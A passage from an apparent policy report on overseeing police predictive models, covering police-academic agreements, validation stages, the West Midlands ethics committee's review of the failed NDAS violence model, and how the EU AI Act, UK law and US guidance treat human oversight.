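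The force would also have to pay for this work. Bex points out that practical solutions can take a lot of time without being interesting enough for an academic publication. The final version of the fraud tool, for example, mostly used simple text-matching rules to extract facts from complaints. An academic whose career depends on publications has little reason to maintain such rules for years unless someone pays for the time.

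### Who is accountable after the academics give advice?

Requiring police to go back to the academics could make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. An officer might treat the academics' reply as the decision, or blame them if something goes wrong. The academics might respond that they only gave general advice about a case they couldn't see.

Drury and Smith want police to "own" the support they get from academics. In a live incident, this should mean academics advise on the model, while the officer in charge decides what to do about the suspect. An academic can say whether a pattern of signals is compatible with the graph, but can't sensibly decide on an arrest without knowing the evidence.

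The academics are still responsible for their advice. Suppose police report that one signal appears too often, and the academics recommend treating it as less reliable. The police make the change, the suspect's estimated threat falls, and he or she carries out an attack. The advice may have been reasonable given what the academics knew if police had withheld a second unusual signal for security reasons, but the academics made a mistake if police had mentioned that signal and they ignored it. An investigator could tell which had happened only if both sides had kept the exact messages.

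Sayer and colleagues make the whole project team responsible for testing a model and its fairness. Teamwork is useful, but a force should also name one person responsible for each decision. Otherwise everyone on the team may assume that someone else has checked whether the scores are out of date.

### What an agreement should secure

The force and the developers should agree on response times before the model goes into use. A university may be able to promise an answer within five working days, but covering all 168 hours of the week would put each of two academics on call for 84 hours. If the force won't pay for more people, the agreement should state that nobody may answer at night, and police should plan a fallback for those hours.

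Under the Warwick protocol, police receive code and a handbook with the prototype. The agreement should require the developers to update both with each new version and to list every change and known limitation. In Chicago, the model was not handed over until the end of the partnership, which defeated much of the purpose of the handover.

The developers need error reports that identify the model version, even if they can't see the cases, and an outside evaluator needs access to the same version that police are using. The force should keep a list of everyone who receives the outputs, so that it can warn them about a fault and remove old scores when it withdraws the model.

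Publication rights are harder to agree on because police have good reasons for secrecy. The University of Amsterdam's *Samenwerking met de Veiligheids- en Weerbaarheidssector* (2026) describes a forum the university held on working with police and defence. Some participants doubted that a university should join a project if it couldn't publish some of the data, but most accepted cooperation under conditions that protected academic independence. Some suggested getting money through an independent research funder instead of directly from a sensitive partner. For a police model, the agreement could give the force 30 days to remove operational details from a draft, but no right to block an unfavourable result.

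Finally, the agreement should name a successor for each key person and require the two to work on the model together for a period. It should also set aside money for maintenance after the research grant ends. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommends planning for this maintenance from the outset. If the force can't find a successor or the money, the agreement should set a date for retiring the model while someone who understands it is still available to help.

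## Who checks a police model before and during its use?

Neither police nor developers can judge their own model impartially, so a force needs assurance, meaning the testing, documentation, monitoring and outside review that justify relying on a model. This table shows a proposed order for this work.

| Stage | Evidence the stage should produce | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|
| Justification of need | The decision to improve, how often police get it wrong now, and why a simpler change won't do | Someone outside the project |
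| Choice of method | A comparison of several methods, including a simple one, on errors, costs and openness to testing | An independent statistician |
| Validation on unseen data | Error rates, overall and by group, on cases that played no part in building or adjusting the model | An evaluator who can rerun the code |
| Silent trial | The model's outputs, officers' decisions and later outcomes for the same live cases | The same evaluator |
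| Approval | A signed decision that lists permitted uses, remaining risks and limits for suspension | Chief officer, after outside advice |
| Monitoring | Diagnostics, overrides, reported faults and what the force did about them | Someone who didn't build the model |
| Periodic review | A new validation and a reasoned decision to continue, change or stop | Outside reviewers |
| Withdrawal | A list of everyone who received outputs, proof that old scores are gone, and an account of what went wrong | Chief officer's delegate |

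In a silent trial, the model scores live cases but officers don't see the scores, as in Durham's blind comparison of HART with custody officers. The trial tests the model on current data, and the scores can't distort the outcomes by changing what police do.

Checking a model's estimates against outcomes can take a long time. In the earlier domestic abuse example, about 31 reports in three months would mention threats to kill. If the model's estimate of 24% is right, serious violence should follow seven or eight of them. If the true rate is only 12%, it should follow about four. But even if 24% is right, there is about a 10% chance that violence would follow four or fewer, so three months of reports isn't enough to tell which rate is correct. A year of reports would probably be enough, but police would need another year to learn the outcomes.

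Police also need a rule for extreme scores during the trial. If the model rates someone as in great danger, keeping the score secret could be indefensible. One person outside the trial could see the highest scores and warn officers when necessary, as long as the evaluator analyses those cases separately.

### Choosing a method for linking frauds

Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models in *Statistical Crime Linkage* for working out which victims of romance fraud had met the same criminal. In romance fraud, someone fakes a relationship to get money. One of the researchers works at the National Crime Agency, which fights serious and organised crime across the UK.

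The data covered 61 solved cases involving 17 suspects, and 300 unsolved ones. Two researchers coded the victims' reports for 400 features, such as whether small requests for money led to bigger ones. After they removed features with too many gaps or no variation, and merged others, 51 remained. The 61 solved cases make 1,830 possible pairs, about 5% of which share a suspect. Each model had to identify those pairs from their matching features.

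Judd and colleagues also graded the methods on two principles from the police chiefs' 2023 covenant on AI. Explainability meant how well people can understand the way a method reaches its output, and transparency meant how easily outsiders can reproduce and test the method. The table shows four of the models, with percentages converted into numbers of pairs.

| Model | Explainability | Transparency | Real links found, out of 18 | False links, out of 348 unlinked pairs |
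|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, the standard method | Adequate | Adequate | 5 | 43 |
| Random forest | Adequate | Adequate | 12 | 193 |
| XGBoost, a sequence of decision trees | Adequate | Moderate | 13 | 156 |
| Support vector machine, with adjusted training data | Moderate | Moderate | 15 | 190 |

They considered a missed link much worse than a false one, so they recommended the support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between linked and unlinked pairs. To make its predictions easier to explain, they added estimates of how much each feature contributed to them. The support vector machine still got lower grades than logistic regression, but they accepted this because it found more links.

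The recommendation looks weak on the paper's own figures. The model flagged 205 of the 366 test pairs, and only 15 of those (one in 14) were real links, compared with one in 20 for pairs picked at random. The paper's text mentions 158 "phantom" links, but its results table shows 190, and 158 is the number of unlinked pairs that the model classified correctly.

A good model should also usually give a linked pair a higher score than an unlinked one. Tossing a coin would get the order right 50% of the time. The recommended model got it right 49.55% of the time, and XGBoost 58.75%.

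Judd and colleagues estimate that their model would save victims £11,830 compared with logistic regression, by identifying more suspects. They put the cost of investigating a fraud at £1,040. At that price, following up the model's 147 extra false links would cost about £153,000. They acknowledge that their costs are crude and leave out emotional harm, but the follow-up would cost about 13 times what victims would save.

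The researchers adjusted every model to do well on the same 366 pairs they used to test it, so the test data weren't truly unseen. They also split the pairs at random, so most victims probably appeared in both the training and test data. Both choices tend to make a model look better than it is.

They then ran the model on the 300 unsolved cases, where it predicted 17,729 links out of a possible 44,850. Depending on one setting, these links implied 3, 84 or 143 suspects. They chose the setting that gave 84 because its ratio of suspects to victims was closest to the ratio in the solved cases. They later called this similarity reassuring, but it can't count as confirmation because they had used it to choose the setting.

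An outsider can find these problems because Judd and colleagues published their settings, costs and full results. Their paper is a good example of how to document a choice of method, but this evidence wouldn't justify a live trial.

### A committee in the West Midlands

West Midlands Police has taken its data projects to an independent ethics committee since 2019. The region's police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, set up the committee. Oswald (2022), writing as its chair, describes its work in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*. Its members include community representatives, senior staff from the force and the commissioner's office, and volunteers with expertise in data science, law, human rights and ethics.

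The project team, usually from the force's in-house Data Analytics Lab, submits a paper and answers questions. Members can then recommend approving the project with minor or major amendments, rejecting it, or asking the team for more information first. The chief constable and the commissioner make the decision. Meetings are private, but the commissioner publishes most of the papers.

Between April 2019 and September 2020, the committee reviewed 18 projects. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) shows that on 1 July 2020 members dealt with eight projects at a meeting scheduled for two and a half hours, which allowed less than 20 minutes for each. They asked for fewer projects, statistical explanations that a lay member could understand, and legal advice in every case.

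The lab had already dropped one of the eight. It had hoped to predict violence from reports of community tension, but the number of reports had stayed fairly steady while violence rose. The data scientists concluded they couldn't build an accurate model, and the committee praised them for stopping.

Oswald notes that the committee's members couldn't start their own investigations and, by 2022, hadn't been able to monitor a tool in live use. They relied on what the force and the lab told them. The committee was therefore much better placed to question a proposal than to discover that an approved model no longer fitted.

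### The violence model that didn't work

The committee also reviewed models from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a project that the Home Office funded and West Midlands Police led. Its founding partners were eight police forces and the National Crime Agency.

One of these models, on "most serious violence", would give everyone known to the police a risk score for committing a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife, according to the National Data Analytics Solution's *Briefing Note NDAS MSV* (2019). The model used data from four forces. A timeline in the National Data Analytics Solution's *NDAS Presentation* (2019) scheduled it to go into use for all nine partners by March 2020.

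In its March update, the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) told the committee that the model didn't work. Preparations for putting it into use had revealed a coding error in the definition of the training data. The team reported that predicting a first offence with a gun or knife "with any degree of precision" had proved unfeasible with the data available.

The team's original estimate, given in a July submission, was that 54 out of 100 people rated high risk in the West Midlands, and 74 out of 100 in West Yorkshire, would commit such an offence (National Data Analytics Solution, 2020). The real numbers were "significantly lower".

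The original numbers were suspiciously high. Of the roughly 400,000 people in the data, 1.9% were serious violent offenders, even counting repeat offences and offences without a weapon. The model had appeared to find future offenders at a rate at least 28 times as high.

The March update doesn't explain how the error inflated the results. One common cause is that information recorded after an offence gets into the training data. If a person's file includes a note from a stabbing investigation, a model can "predict" the stabbing from the note. Testing the model on other people won't reveal this if the same faulty code prepared their files. An evaluator would have to check the original records to see what police knew on the date of each prediction.

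In spring 2020, the committee asked for more information. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *WMP & Home Office Responses May 2020* (2020) records the committee's advice to examine whether police data leave out too much to support predictions of violence. One member was glad that the team had found its own mistake, but warned that an inaccurate model could have led to unjustified coercive action against people. Another asked why the team was looking for a different question to answer before it had worked out why the first attempt failed.

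The team came back in July with a very different proposal. The new model no longer required a first offence or a weapon, which made its predictions more precise, though not as precise as the team had once believed. Police would use it alongside their existing methods. To see how this might work, the team applied the model to a historical list from Project Guardian, a West Midlands operation against knife crime.

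| People on the Guardian list | Number | Committed serious violence within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Model also rated them at elevated risk | 29 | 13 (45%) |
| Model didn't | 36 | 11 (31%) |
| Total | 65 | 24 (37%) |

The NDAS team took this as an early sign that the model could help, but stressed that the results were preliminary and the model wasn't ready for use. With so few people, the gap between 45% and 31% could easily be due to chance. Police who concentrated on the 29 would have passed over 11 of the 24 people who later committed serious violence.

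The committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. Members said they still had too little information about how the model would improve decisions, why its accuracy was good enough, and how police would avoid harming young people through unfair or coercive interventions. They had raised these concerns before, and several felt that the project was moving forward whatever they said.

Their advice wasn't binding, but the National Data Analytics Solution's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2021) describes the violence model as "paused due to the inclusion of predictive analytics". NDAS lost its funding on 30 September 2022. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2023), the project deleted its data that October, while West Midlands Police kept the code. The only model the minutes list as having gone into use was for finding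 modern slavery.

The project's own staff caught the error, and the committee then opposed the replacement. Members who read papers for a quarterly meeting could hardly have found a coding error, but they could and did ask what police would do with the scores. That was still a problem after the team fixed the code. A force needs to check both the code and how police will use the scores, and the code check should come earlier than it did here, before anyone reports figures like 54 and 74 as results.

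### Has the committee made a difference?

In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues evaluated the committee using its documents and 26 interviews. They conclude that such a committee can make police AI more valid and responsible, but only if it has a clear function, visible support from the chief constable and the commissioner, and members who genuinely represent the community. Operational officers also have to explain how they will use the outputs.

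Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* summarises the evaluation more strongly, saying that the committee's advice "directly influenced" the development of tools. But Oswald led the evaluation while chairing the committee, and Paterson-Young had also been a member. Some interviewees may have been reluctant to criticise the committee to its chair.

The minutes offer some support that doesn't depend on interviews. In November 2022, the lab reported on a trial of a model that scores offenders by the harm they might do. An external evaluation had found "over classification" errors, missing people and too little training. The lab planned to redesign the dashboard and add information about people police had suspected but couldn't charge. The committee praised the lab for inviting outside evaluation but wouldn't endorse the use of suspect data without a more detailed proposal.

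The committee is now called the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. In its 2024/25 annual report, the panel credits its members' concerns for a change to a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls, which now tells callers they aren't talking to a person. Members also worried that a model for predicting serious crime by or against people involved in stalking cases might make too many errors, and asked to see it again after more work. The panel is reporting on its own success, but both examples are specific enough for someone else to check.

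West Midlands Police said in December 2025 that it was using four machine-learning models. The committee's tracker already lists its questions and recommendations for each project. If the force added its response to each recommendation and the model's error rate a year later, outsiders could judge the committee's influence without asking its chair.

### What can the public find out?

Publishing a model's accuracy helps only if people can understand the figures. In 2020, a committee member took the modern slavery model's figure of 60.6% to mean that it correctly identified about 60 of every 100 cases. The NDAS team replied that the figure was recall, the share of real cases that the model finds, and that the model failed to identify 17.02% of cases. But a model that finds 60.6% of real cases misses 39.4% of them, so the 17.02% must be a share of something else, perhaps all the records in the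 test.

The committee asked for a simpler format that gives the number of people in the data, how many the model would identify, how many of those would be mistakes, and how many real cases it would miss.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the UK government's template for this kind of information, first published in 2021. A public body fills in a short summary for general readers and a longer technical record, covering who is responsible for the tool, what data it uses, how it affects decisions and what the risks are. The government made it compulsory for its own departments in 2024, but not for police forces. West Midlands Police and the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces were among the first to publish records.

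For *The UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard*, Oswald, Chambers and colleagues (2022) interviewed people in policing and technology companies while the government was still testing the standard's template. They found no overriding reason to leave police out of the standard. Interviewees thought that publishing records could earn public trust and help forces learn from one another. They also wanted exemptions for sensitive methods and clearer guidance on how to describe accuracy. Some feared that the standard would become just another form to fill in.

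A published record tells people that a tool exists. In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess describe a database that Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police launched in 2016. It has held mental health records, police intelligence and details of teenage pregnancies, and covers nearly half a million people. For years, few of them knew about it, so most had little chance to correct a mistake or object. But a published record doesn't test the model. If NDAS had filled one in at the start of 2020, it would presumably have included the wrong figures of 54 and 74.

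### Should institutions justify a tool before people supervise it?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual outputs. He argues that this is the wrong safeguard because most research suggests that people can't do it reliably. He concludes that the policies therefore give a false sense of security, and make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools and then blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

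He would let governments use algorithms, but not let the algorithms decide alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish this justification, and could use the tool only after public review and approval. An algorithm that violates basic rights or can't be trusted would fail, however many people supervised it.

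The West Midlands committee does part of this. It asks for reasons before a tool goes into use and advises an elected commissioner. But it can't block a project, and the force doesn't have to prove that officers can recognise the model's errors. Under Green's rule, the NDAS team would have had to show that officers made better decisions with the violence model than without it. The committee repeatedly asked for something close to this.

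Green's rule might not have exposed the coding error, because the team could have written a sincere and convincing justification using the wrong figures, so someone still has to check the evidence. A secret plot model would also need a different kind of review, in which a panel with security clearance reads the full justification and publishes only its conclusion.

Supporters of human discretion have a good reply to part of Green's argument. Police officers, judges and social workers constantly meet situations that no rule anticipated, and many people believe that a decision about someone should respond to that person's circumstances. Green sets out this case himself, citing research by Lipsky and Zacka on public officials and Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement. But discretion can also lead to biased or arbitrary treatment, which is one reason governments turn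 to algorithms.

Evidence from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County also suggests that his verdict on human oversight is somewhat too harsh. Staff there made up for many of the tool's mistakes in individual cases, but that didn't make the tool safe. A force should therefore let officers override a model, but not count that power as evidence that the model is good enough.

Some campaigners think no amount of checking would be enough. In its 2019 report *Policing by Machine*, the British civil-liberties group Liberty called on police to stop using predictive programs. It argued that the programs learn from records of past policing and so repeat its biases. Fair Trials has also campaigned for a ban.

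Validation can't fully answer this objection if the outcomes used to test the model are biased too. Suppose two groups commit the same number of offences, but police catch 40% of offenders in one and 20% in the other. A model that predicts arrests will rate the first group as twice as risky, and later arrests will appear to confirm its predictions. Models that predict burglaries reported by victims depend less on where officers choose to look, so the objection is weaker for them. It is strongest for models that use arrests or police suspicion to score people, and a force should have to answer it at the justification stage, before it pays anyone to build the model.

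## What do law and official guidance require?

As of December 2026, police in the EU, the UK and the US can generally disregard a model's output, but no general law requires them to contact its developers. The EU's AI Act will require this for some tools from 2 December 2027. This table lists the main laws and guidance.

| Instrument | Whom it binds in December 2026 | Must police contact the developers? |
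|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | Suppliers and users in the EU, including police | No |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk tools | Nobody yet, but developers and police from December 2027 | Yes, if the tool presents a risk or there is a serious incident |
| Data Protection Act 2018, Part 3 | UK police forces | No |
| Public law | UK police forces | Not expressly, though a force may have to make enquiries |
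| ALGO-CARE checklist | Nobody | No |
| Police chiefs' 2023 Covenant | Nobody by law | No |
| College of Policing guidance | Nobody by law, but forces in England and Wales should take it into account | Each force sets its own escalation route |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies, but not state or local police | No |
| A model US state statute on police AI | Nobody until a state adopts it | It focuses on disclosure instead |

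### Which police tools the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed duties for others, which it classes as high-risk. According to Statewatch's *Annex I*, the high-risk uses in law enforcement include assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and their risk of offending or reoffending.

The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives non-binding draft examples. They class domestic violence risk scores, like VioGén's, as high-risk, along with scores that police use to estimate whether someone in custody will reoffend, as Durham did with HART. Burglary maps like those of the Dutch Crime Anticipation System fall outside the category because they score places. The draft also leaves out tools that link crimes to one another, like the romance fraud model, although a false link could easily lead police to investigate an innocent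 person.

The draft examples don't include a plot model. The closest is a high-risk tool that monitors online posts and flags people for possible extremist affiliation. A plot model also evaluates one person's behaviour, so it would probably be high-risk too. It could still fall under the Act if it were built from expert judgement, since the Act has separate data rules for high-risk systems developed without training.

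Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a tool is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so adding a human in the loop doesn't lower its classification. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk tools. Developers can claim an exemption for some minor tools, such as software that checks whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk form. But under the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they have to document the claim, and a tool that profiles people can never be exempt.

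The EU AI Act's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone has applied since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A custody tool like HART would probably be legal, since police use it after an arrest. The abandoned NDAS violence model, which was meant to score everyone known to the police, would have come much closer to breaching the ban if an EU force had used it.

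According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act doesn't apply to tools used exclusively for national security, whatever kind of body uses them. A model that tracks only suspected terrorists might therefore be exempt from every duty in the Act, but it would lose that exemption if police also used it for ordinary organised crime. A post on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, argues that national security and public security are difficult to separate in practice. Forces and regulators might therefore disagree about whether the Act covers these tools, which are the hardest for outsiders to examine.

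### The postponed duties

The duties for high-risk tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for police tools, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

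Tools already in use must comply from December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, but tools for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the Act covers Spain's VioGén-2 and the ministry doesn't redesign it, the duties won't apply to it for more than three and a half years.

This rule could discourage repairs. Suppose diagnostics show in 2028 that an older model's graph is wrong. If redrawing the graph counts as a significant change, the force must meet all the high-risk requirements as soon as it makes the repair, but it can wait until 2030 if it keeps using the faulty graph. Regulators could reduce this problem by explaining which repairs count as significant changes.

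### "Disregard and reconsult" compared with the AI Act

The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is mainly about design. Developers must supply a high-risk tool in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. Those people must also be able to stop the tool safely, decide not to use it in a particular situation, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 14 leaves them to decide when to disregard an output.

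Article 26 puts duties on the deployer, the body that uses the tool, which would usually be the police force. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the force must follow the instructions for use, monitor the tool, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, which would help developers reconstruct a fault.

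The force must suspend a tool if it has reason to think the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when officers follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider, the Act's term for whoever supplies the tool or puts it into service under their own name. This table compares these duties with Drury and Smith's rule.

| | Drury and Smith's rule | AI Act from December 2027 |
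|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Diagnostics suggest the choice of model was inappropriate | Reason to think the tool presents a risk, or a serious incident |
| Disregarding the output in one case | Compulsory | Optional |
| Suspending the whole tool | Not covered | Compulsory if the tool presents a risk |
| Whom to tell | The academic team | The provider and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act |
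| Deadline | None | Without undue delay, or immediately after a serious incident |
| If the developers can't be reached | Not covered | After a serious incident, the force follows the provider's reporting rules itself |
| Secrets | Police describe faults in general terms | The duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data |
| Fallback | Not specified | Not specified |

The Warwick protocol and the AI Act differ most in what triggers them. Under the protocol, a plot model whose outputs are too vague to help anyone doesn't fit, and police would go back to the academics. The same model might not endanger anyone, so the Act's duty to suspend it might never arise. If a tool were dangerous, a national regulator would hear about it under the Act, but only the academics would under Drury and Smith's rule.

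The earlier example of elderly parents fits the wording of Article 26 awkwardly. A model of couples that gives dangerously low scores to abused parents clearly presents a risk, but the duty to suspend covers only risks that arise when police follow the instructions. If the instructions limit the tool to couples, the force has already broken them and should have stopped at the first report about a parent. If the instructions don't mention this limit, the duty to suspend applies. Developers should therefore state plainly which cases a model covers, because this affects both what police may do with it and whom they must tell when it fails.

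The exception for operational data is also open to interpretation. On a narrow reading, police must report the fault but can leave out operational data. On a broad reading, a force could report nothing by claiming that it can't describe the fault without revealing such data. The narrow reading makes more sense, since police following the Warwick protocol already report faults without revealing operational data.

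### When police are their own provider

The duty to inform the provider may not help a force that runs its own version of an academic model. The definition of a provider in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* includes a public authority that has a tool developed and puts it into service under its own name. A force could well meet that definition if it takes a university's prototype, replaces the secret tables and runs the result behind its firewall. It would then be both provider and deployer, and the duty would mean one department of the force informing another.

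Two European Union rules, both revised in 2026, could involve the academics again. The provider of a high-risk tool must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies part of it, covering the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. When someone else becomes the provider of an existing tool, for example by modifying it substantially, the original provider must cooperate, including by handing over documentation, describing known limitations and ways the tool can fail, and giving access for testing. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine.

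Both rules have gaps. The duty to make a written agreement doesn't cover most software released to the public under a free, open-source licence. Academics might well release a prototype this way, since it contains nothing secret. The original provider doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Neither rule sets a deadline for the academics to answer.

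### Automated decisions in UK law

The AI Act doesn't govern how British forces use these tools in the UK. The closest British statute is Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers police use of personal data for law enforcement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Part 3's rules on automated decisions, and the new rules have applied since February 2026.

Under the old rules, police could not make a significant decision entirely by automated means unless another law required or authorised it. They now have more freedom, except where the decision relies on sensitive data such as someone's race, health or religion. When a force makes such an automated decision, it must tell the person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The force can withhold these safeguards if they would harm, for example, an investigation or national security,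 but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

All this applies only to decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't fully define the phrase, but it requires forces to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations that settle whether particular situations involve it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, has long advised that reviewers must do more than routinely apply a recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and should weigh it alongside other factors.

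The sergeant from the start closes every case that scores below 10% without opening the file, which probably isn't meaningful involvement. But the rules cover only decisions that have a significant adverse effect on the person whose data police are using. Closing a case benefits the suspect. The victim would have to argue that losing the investigation was a significant adverse effect, and a court might disagree in a minor case.

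An officer can be meaningfully involved in a decision and still rely on a model that doesn't fit the case. Suppose the officer reads the whole file on an abused parent, considers the model's score of 2.3% and decides it is reasonable. The decision isn't automated, so the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply, and the test of human involvement gives the officer no reason to call the developers.

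Part 3 also requires police to keep personal data accurate. If a force sends incorrect data to another body and later finds the mistake, it must notify that body without delay. This duty clearly covers a record that wrongly omits threats to kill, but it is less clear whether it covers a risk score, because a score is only an estimate.

Some plot models may come under different rules. The 2025 Act lets ministers apply Part 4 of the 2018 Act, which was written for the intelligence services, to certain work that police do jointly with an intelligence service.

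### Why an officer can't hand the decision to a model

Under public law, the rules courts use to review decisions by public bodies, a person with a legal discretion must actually exercise it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the planning minister had a policy of refusing permission to extract minerals from certain farmland unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court quashed a refusal because the planning minister had in effect let a colleague decide.

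A chief constable who ordered officers to follow a model in every case would probably make the same mistake. *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970) allows public bodies to have even quite firm policies, as long as the decision-maker stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A force could therefore tell officers to follow a score normally, but it couldn't safely forbid them to depart from it when they learn something the model has no input for.

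This rule protects the power to override a model but doesn't require anyone to check whether the model fits. *Tameside* (1976) comes closer to requiring that. In that case, the House of Lords held that decision-makers must take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need. Suppose a diagnostic has failed, the in-house team can't explain why, and the developers can be reached by phone. An officer who keeps relying on the model without asking anyone might be breaching the *Tameside* duty. But courts usually let public bodies decide how much to enquire, and intervene only when no reasonable body would have been satisfied with the enquiries made. They would be especially reluctant to criticise an officer who had only an hour to prevent an attack.

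Equality law creates a stronger duty to investigate. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of facial recognition in public places. The force had never properly checked whether the software was less accurate for women or people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer wouldn't reveal details of its training data because they were commercially confidential. The court understood the company's position, but held that the police still had to satisfy themselves that the software wasn't biased, and couldn't delegate this duty.

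The force also pointed out that officers checked each match before acting on it. The court didn't accept this as a substitute for testing the software, since people make mistakes in identification too. Under *Bridges*, police don't have to contact developers whenever a model looks wrong. But if the suspected fault affects one racial group more than another, a force would find it hard to meet its duty without asking the developers or testing the model independently.

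Since *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), human rights law has required police to take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. If officers already know that a man has bought a weapon and is driving to his former partner's house, they can't use a risk score of 2.3% to justify staying at the station.

### British police guidance

Oswald and colleagues published the ALGO-CARE checklist in 2018, in the same paper as their account of HART. The name stands for advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. Under "advisory", for example, a force should ask whether an officer keeps the discretion to decide. The checklist has influenced police practice, but the law does not require forces to use it.

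Two of its questions are relevant to calling the developers. Under "ownership", a force should ask whether it needs the right to see and amend the source code. Chicago's police might have avoided some of their trouble if they had asked this in 2012. Under "explainable", a force should ask whether it can call on a data scientist to explain and justify the tool, much as it would call on a forensic pathologist. Both questions help a force make sure that expert help is available, but neither covers when an operator should use it.

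The National Police Chiefs' Council published its Covenant for Using AI in Policing in 2023. According to Judd and colleagues, its six principles are that AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. They add that forces should document their algorithms and let outsiders test them, including by trying to make them fail. Such tests could reveal a misfit before a force starts using a tool. But the Covenant is a voluntary commitment by police chiefs, and its principles don't require a force to agree who will repair its model.

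College of Policing guidance has more practical detail, including the command structure and contingency plans described earlier. The College expects forces to take its authorised professional practice into account and to have a good reason for departing from it, although it isn't legislation. A force that ignored it could therefore face difficult questions at an inquest or in court. For most British forces, a contingency plan with the developers' names and phone number would probably do more than any of the statutes to make sure someone calls them.

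A national body may eventually make this more consistent. In its January 2026 white paper on police reform, the government announced a national centre for AI in policing, called Police.AI, and a public register of the tools that forces use. As a statement of policy, the white paper doesn't bind forces, and the existing transparency standard is voluntary for police. A useful register would record each tool's developer, current version and any suspension, so a force that found a fault could warn others using the same tool.

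### Does human review lower the risk class in the United States?

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to have safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training, a chance for affected people to appeal and a way for the public to comment. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them.

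Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises how the Department of Homeland Security applies this definition. Several of the department's tools are of a kind the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, but the department classed them otherwise because it doesn't rely fully on their outputs when making decisions. Froude, who works for the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole that an agency can use whenever a person technically makes the final decision.

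One example is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects a person. The department argues that the tower only reports that something is there. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

Her argument about the tower is convincing. Agents can review the tower's alerts, but they get no alert when it misses someone. The same problem affects any tool that selects a few cases for human attention and leaves the rest unseen.

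She goes too far when she suggests that people can't act independently of an output once they have seen it. Hotline staff in Allegheny County often did, though they could check the original records. An agency that wants credit for human review should have to show that its own staff can also act independently.

The department's approach also weakens the review it relies on. If having a reviewer makes a tool low-impact, the agency no longer has to meet the memorandum's requirements for training and impact assessment, which would help the reviewer do the job well. Under the AI Act, having a reviewer doesn't change a tool's class, and the provider must design the tool so that the reviewer can understand and stop it. The European approach is better on this point, although its duties haven't taken effect yet and the American ones have.

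The memorandum doesn't bind state or local police, who do most American policing. Their duties depend on state and local law. The Policing Project's *Artificial intelligence disclosure and inventory* proposes a statute that any state could adopt. Police would have to inventory the AI they use in criminal investigations or to write reports, and publish a policy on that AI. They would also have to say in their reports when they had used AI, so that prosecutors could tell the defendant.

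Disclosure could show that a model didn't fit the case, even if police had missed or ignored the problem. A defence lawyer who learns that a model helped to identify the client can ask what kinds of cases the developers built it from and how often it is wrong. If the police can't answer, the prosecution may have to call the developers as witnesses.

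## Does the same rule work for commercial and generative AI tools?

Police can disregard a company's tool as easily as a university's, but getting help from its developers may be much harder. This matters because companies built more than half of the tools that Taka and colleagues found.

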